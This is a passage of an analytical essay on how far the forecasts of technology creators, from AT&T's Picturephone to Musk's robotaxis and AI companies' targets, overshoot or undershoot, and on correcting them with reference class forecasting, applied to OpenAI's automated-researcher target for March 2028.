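| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | Public | Size | Overshoot | Slip of at least 4.5 |
| OpenAI staff, 2022: ChatGPT's first users | Private | Size | Undershoot | −1 or lower |
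| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | Public | Date | Overshoot | Slip of 2.5 to 3 |
| OpenAI: a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 | Company target | Size | Slight overshoot | +0.05 to +0.10 |
| OpenAI, 2025: a research intern by September 2026 | Public | Date | On time | Slip of about 1 |
| Anthropic, January 2026: that year's revenue | Private, to investors | Size | Undershoot | −0.45 or lower |

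The creators' errors were more one-sided on dates than on size. Of their six date forecasts, five came true late or have not come true, and the sixth was on time by OpenAI's own definition of an intern. Their size forecasts include six overshoots, four undershoots and Hubbard's near miss, a split that chance alone would often produce.

Three of the four private forecasts of size were too low, while four of the six public ones were too high. That fits the idea that creators promise more than they expect. But ten hand-picked cases can't establish it, and two of the three low private forecasts come from the same AI boom.

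Creators overestimated most when their inventions depended on something else being in place first. A Picturephone was useful only if other people had one, a reactor needed a licence and a site, and a robotaxi needs a city's permission. Mobile phones and ChatGPT, which their makers underestimated, worked with networks and computers that people already had. Such patterns are easy to find in a few cases after the event, so this one only suggests where to look for errors.

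### Planning from the inside

People usually forecast a project by imagining how their plan will unfold. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo call this the inside view. They argue that it makes forecasts too optimistic, because planners treat their own case as unique and neglect data on past projects. The outside view bases the forecast on what happened to similar projects.

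In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) asked 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners to estimate the odds of success for their own business and for "any business like yours". On average, the owners gave their own business 8.1 chances in 10 and similar businesses 5.9. A third gave their own business 10 out of 10. Badly prepared owners were as hopeful as well-prepared ones. Earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of businesses last more than five years under the same owner, but Cooper and colleagues did not track how these owners did.

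Cassar (2010), in *Are Individuals Entering Self-Employment Overly Optimistic?*, compared expectations with results and found that people starting businesses overestimated both their chance of getting the business running and their later sales. According to Nesta's *Optimism and entrepreneurship*, 81% of them expected to end up with an operating business and 48% did, while 62% overestimated their first year's sales. Those who had drawn up projected accounts made less accurate sales forecasts. On this evidence, the detailed spreadsheet that an investor might take as a sign of care is also a sign that the founder is absorbed in a plan.

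Independent inventors are harder to discourage than most people. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, a study by Thomas Åstebro and colleagues, found that of those given well-founded advice to stop working on an invention, 29% kept spending money on it and 51% kept spending time. The optimists among them spent 166% more than the pessimists. Such persistence isn't always foolish. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Astebro, 2003) looked at 1,091 inventions, of which only 75 reached the market. Of those 75, 60% lost money, but six returned more than 1,400%, and someone who had invested in all 1,091 would have earned 11.4% a year. The typical invention therefore fails, but anyone who dismisses them all will miss the few whose returns cover the losses on the others.

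Established firms also find new products hard to forecast. O'Reilly's *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks* puts the average accuracy of firms' forecasts at 72% for cheaper versions of an existing product and 40% for products new to the world. Those figures do not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) measured the direction of error by asking more than 6,000 American firms to predict their sales for the next three months and checking the answers against payment records. Nearly all the forecasters were founders or chief executives. The forecasts were 16% too high on average, and only 18% of them came within 10% of actual sales.

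An overshoot of 16% is a log error of +0.06, against +3.3 for the Picturephone. The two are comparable only if optimism compounds. If a firm built each quarterly forecast on the last and overshot by another 16% each time, its forecast would be nearly 380 times too high after ten years.

The inside view fits AT&T well, since Julius Molnar of Bell Labs judged the Picturephone partly by how much his colleagues liked it. It also fits Edison's doll and Brin's five-year forecast. It does not fit OpenAI's staff, who knew ChatGPT well but underestimated how widely it would spread. Close knowledge may make people more certain but not more optimistic. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts were more overconfident about the experiments they knew best, and in general they predicted no better than trainees.

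### Promises that raise money

Owners are probably half aware that they are too optimistic, because they correct most of the bias when paid to. Bloom and colleagues randomly varied how much they paid for an accurate forecast. Owners who could earn the top reward of $400 cut their average optimism by about three quarters, whereas training in forecasting made no difference. Bloom and colleagues suggest that owners stay optimistic to motivate themselves, their employees or their investors. The payments did little for accuracy, because most of the error was random scatter, and their effect had disappeared by the next survey.

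Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe how such hopes work in science, using the example of xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. In the early 1990s, one leading British company expected clinical trials in 1996. Researchers and regulators whom Brown and Michael interviewed some years later considered those expectations unrealistic. One biotechnology researcher said of newer stem cell work that people were after money and "the pressure is to hype".

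Brown and Michael argue that a scientist can be unsure as a researcher and certain as an entrepreneur without feeling any contradiction. The entrepreneur gains as soon as the share price rises, while investors and patients suffer most of the harm if the promise fails. A few interviews can't show how common this is.

A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, raises money on the stock market and then merges with a private firm, which becomes a listed company. At the time, American law gave firms in these mergers some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts that firms selling shares in the ordinary way did not have. In *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) examined twenty years of American SPAC mergers. Four in five came with financial projections, which extended nearly four years ahead on average.

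Firms that merged with SPACs met only 35% of the revenue projections that had come due. They met or beat 42% of their one-year forecasts but only 21% of their two-year ones, according to an appendix to *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*. The firms projected average growth of 116% a year, while companies that had recently listed in the ordinary way were growing at 41%. After the merger, the firms largely stopped making long forecasts. Only 38% gave any guidance in the first year, and it looked about seven months ahead.

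Bold projections seem to have persuaded the public. *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* links faster projected growth to more buying by small investors and higher share returns around the announcement, and later to poor results and lawsuits. Professional investors showed little reaction. Among the space companies that pitched SPAC mergers in 2021, only Rocket Lab beat its revenue target for the following year, according to SpaceNews, and it was on track to miss its 2023 target.

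Creators exaggerate much less when their listeners can punish them for it. UNSW BusinessThink's *How investors and entrepreneurs can successfully play the forecasting game* reports a study of start-ups' yearly forecasts to their existing investors. Those forecasts were too high by 22% on average, a log error of +0.09. Investors noticed the excess and rated the company as riskier, and optimism did not help it win the next round of funding. The venture capitalist Guy Kawasaki's rule is to multiply any start-up's projection by 0.1 and add a year. That would cut these firms' forecasts far too much, although it would not have cut Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis nearly enough.

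Fundraising is a good explanation for Musk's robotaxi forecast and the dates given by cultured meat companies, but a poor one for the Picturephone, on which AT&T spent about $500 million. Fundraising can also lead creators to lower their forecasts, as it may have done with Anthropic's low revenue figure for 2026.

### Who starts companies, and which products they launch

Optimists are more likely to start companies, and starting one also makes people more optimistic. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2014), in *Entrepreneurship*, separated the two effects by following the same people over time. Employees who later became self-employed already overestimated their future finances by more than employees who never did, and they overestimated by even more once they were self-employed.

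UNSW BusinessThink describes a study in which founders' forecasts were 15% too high and hired chief executives' forecasts were 27% too high. If selection were the main cause, founders should have been the more optimistic group. The researchers think hired managers care less about harming a relationship they may soon leave. The forecasts were partly tactical, though, so founders may have been more optimistic than their forecasts showed.

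Selecting which products to launch can also make forecasts too high, even if the forecasters aren't optimists. In the *From Noise to Bias* experiments, people's errors balanced out across all the products they considered, but their estimates were too high for the products they chose to launch. Suppose a firm considers ten products, each of which would sell 100,000 units. Its forecasts are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log error, or about a factor of two. If it launches the product with the highest forecast, that forecast will have an average log error of +0.46, making it almost three times too high. A second, independent forecast of the chosen product is not biased upward, so averaging the two on the log scale cuts the average error to +0.23.

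This may help explain why large organisations with no founder in charge, such as AT&T and the Atomic Energy Commission, also overshot, since they too had chosen what to promote from a longer list. But a factor of three is much smaller than AT&T's overshoot, which was a factor of two thousand.

The same process hides forecasts that were too low. A firm that expects poor sales cancels the product, and nobody learns whether it was right. *The Forecaster's Dilemma* calls the result the Survivor's Curse. Even unbiased forecasters look optimistic, because only their hopeful forecasts are tested. AT&T's consultants reported in 1971 that there was no market for mobile phones at any price. If no other company had been able to sell them, nobody would have learned that the forecast was wrong.

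### Why creators undershoot

Optimism, salesmanship and selection mostly push forecasts up. Motorola, IBM's salesmen, OpenAI's staff and Anthropic all went wrong in the other direction.

One cause is that creators judge a future product by its present buyers. The National Research Council warns against assuming that future generations will accept a technology no more readily than today's users do. It also quotes research by Gerard Tellis, who blames the fall of leading firms on their "lack of vision of the mass market". Motorola's projection made sense for a costly car phone bought by businesses. Outsiders make the same mistake. When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, PC Magazine expected sales to start well and then plummet. Apple has since sold 2.2 billion iPhones, according to Arthur D. Little's *Take off or trough?*.

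Assuming that today's conditions will last can make a forecast too low or too high. Motorola and the International Energy Agency underestimated how far prices would fall. The Atomic Energy Commission expected electricity demand to keep growing as it had and reactors to stay affordable, and neither happened. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, checked a study of medical devices after five years and found that experts had wrongly expected some devices and wrongly ruled out others. They attribute both errors to experts' difficulty in reasoning abstractly about what a device is for. Edison's list has the same fault, since he expected people to use his machine for dictation and his customers wanted music.

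Other low figures are deliberate. A company that must order capacity in advance loses some profit, c_u, on each unit of demand it can't serve, and some money, c_o, on each unit of capacity it can't sell. The order Q that earns the most on average satisfies:

P(demand ≤ Q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

If overbuilding and underbuilding cost the same, a company should plan for its median forecast. If overbuilding costs three times as much, it should plan for a level that demand has only a 25% chance of falling below. A company that expects $50 billion in revenue, give or take a factor of two, should then plan for about $31 billion. That is a log error of −0.2, even though its forecast wasn't pessimistic. Anthropic's revenue projection for 2026 had a log error more than twice as large, so this kind of caution would account for less than half of it.

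Kahneman and Lovallo would call some of this caution excessive, because a firm that weighs each gamble alone overlooks that its wins and losses will partly cancel. This criticism is fair for a firm with many small projects, but Anthropic was placing one order large enough to bankrupt it. Forecasters inside a firm also have a motive to go low, which *The Forecaster's Dilemma* calls Prophet's Fear. Everyone can see the losses from a forecast that is too high, but nobody notices the sales missed when a forecast is too low.

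The guesses in the office bet on ChatGPT were most likely still too low because its makers had long been familiar with earlier models. The explanations above don't apply, since a high guess carried no penalty and the product was free.

### How to correct a creator's forecast

Planners of roads and railways already have a method for correcting optimistic plans. Reference class forecasting sets the plan beside a group of comparable past projects and uses their results. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes advice from the American Planning Association in 2005 to use it alongside traditional methods. Adapted to creators' forecasts, it has six steps:

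1. Classify the claim. Decide whether it is a forecast, a target or a promise, and whether it concerns what a system can do, how many people will use it, or jobs.
2. Ask what the speaker loses by being wrong. A founder who must face the same investors next year has more to lose than one whose shareholders can sue only with difficulty.
3. Find a reference class of past forecasts that resemble this one, including those that came true.
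4. Apply the class's typical error. For a size, divide the forecast by 10 to the power of the mean log error. For a date, multiply the promised wait by the median slip ratio.
5. Widen the range. The owners in Bloom and colleagues' survey gave ranges implying about half the true variance, so a range like theirs should be roughly 1.4 times as wide.
6. Compare the result with a simple trend and with forecasters who have no stake.

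It helps to choose the reference class before hearing the company's story. In *The outside view*, Collins describes an experiment in which people chose between two treatments for an invented disease. When a treatment with a 90% success rate came with a story about a patient who did well, 90% of people chose it, compared with 39% when the story was about a patient who did badly.

Even a well-chosen reference class shows only roughly where the answer lies, as Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly. In 1976 he was on a team writing a school course on decision making, and a colleague made a grim forecast by comparing the team with similar ones. The forecast proved strikingly accurate, but Kahneman wrote in the same article that its accuracy was "surely a fluke".

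### OpenAI's automated researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 2.4 years later. The target concerns what the system can do, not how widely it will be used. OpenAI would lose little by missing the target, and it gains from announcing it, since the announcement may attract investors and staff. OpenAI will also probably judge the result itself, as it did with the research intern.

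The five self-driving promises, from Brin's to Musk's, are one possible reference class. They resemble OpenAI's goal because both require a machine to do a whole skilled job alone, including in rare situations. None of the five companies met its date, and the median slip ratio is at least 1.9. Multiplying OpenAI's 2.4 years by 1.9 gives 4.6 years, which moves the researcher's arrival to mid-2030 or later.

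Capability forecasts by AI companies and their leaders form another class. Ten of the eleven have come due or will by the end of 2026, and four of those ten were right or probably right. The median slip ratio is only just above 1, because two forecasts due at the end of 2026 fall in the middle of the ranking. The median will rise for as long as those two remain unmet. For now, this class suggests that the researcher will arrive a little after March 2028.

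A simple rule turns hits into a probability without treating a short run of failures as proof. It adds one to the hits and two to the total:

P(on time) = (hits + 1) / (forecasts + 2)

| Reference class | Met their date | Median slip ratio | Corrected date | Chance of March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving promises | 0 of 5 | At least 1.9 | Mid-2030 or later | 1/7, or 14% |
| AI leaders' capability forecasts | 4 of 10 | Just over 1 so far | Spring 2028 or later | 5/12, or 42% |

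The two answers differ by more than two years, and one probability is three times the other. The range of dates within each class is wider still. The self-driving class has slip ratios from 1.6 to 4.5, which give dates from autumn 2029 to 2036, and some of the self-driving promises may never come true. The AI class has slip ratios up to 3, which give dates from about the target date to early 2033.

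Neither class is a close match. The self-driving class probably gives too pessimistic a forecast, because a car's mistake can kill someone, while a research agent's mistake in a data centre wastes some computing time. The AI class probably gives too optimistic a forecast, because its successes were limited tasks, and running a whole research project is much broader. A reader with no reason to prefer either class could take the midpoint between the two forecasts, which gives a chance of about 28% and a central date in 2029. The chance that OpenAI will announce success by March 2028 is higher, because OpenAI can choose the definition of success.

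One way to check the March 2028 date is to extend the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. In February 2026 the best public model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person well over eight hours. Suppose a research project takes three months, or about 500 working hours. Going from eight hours to 500 takes six doublings, so task length would have to double about every four months to get there by March 2028. That pace isn't absurd, because the models were ahead of the trend that Julian Schrittwieser had extended in 2025. But completing a software task half the time is easier than running a research project alone.

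Outside forecasters expect a later date. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That is a much harder test than OpenAI's, and past surveys in the series gave dates that were too late, so the result should move the estimate only slightly.

### An AI that speeds up its own development

Unlike reactors and robotaxis, AI already does part of the work of building the next AI. If it speeds that work up, forecasts based on past delays in either class will overestimate the delay for AI.

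The size of this effect depends on how much of the work AI takes over. On the self-driving class's estimate, the researcher is about three and a half years away from December 2026. To arrive by March 2028, OpenAI would have to move about 2.7 times as fast. If AI did a share a of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a)

If Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, as Anthropic estimates, the speed-up would be at most 1.35 times, enough to bring a date of mid-2030 forward to mid-2029. A speed-up of 2.7 times would need a share of at least 63%. That may not be far off, since the share was close to zero in February. But these calculations assume that the tasks Claude leads take no time, and experiments still have to wait for computers. The objection is also less new than it sounds, because engineers have used computers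 to design better computers for decades. That may be one reason forecasts about computing have done better than others.

The usual reply is that adoption still depends on people and institutions. Brown and Michael cite research by Geels and Smit, who found that predictions often fail because they treat technology as the driving force and society as a set of barriers to overcome. Faster research does not shorten licensing hearings. California still banned Waymo from freeways after its software improved, and physicians still had to sign off on scans after scan reading improved.

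That reply is strong for hospitals, roads and power stations, but weak for anything a person can open in a browser, as ChatGPT's first five days showed. It hardly applies to the automated researcher, because OpenAI would be its first user and needs no outside customer to start. Institutions would matter later, when people tried to use its discoveries. If it designed a drug, doctors would still have to test the drug on patients for years.
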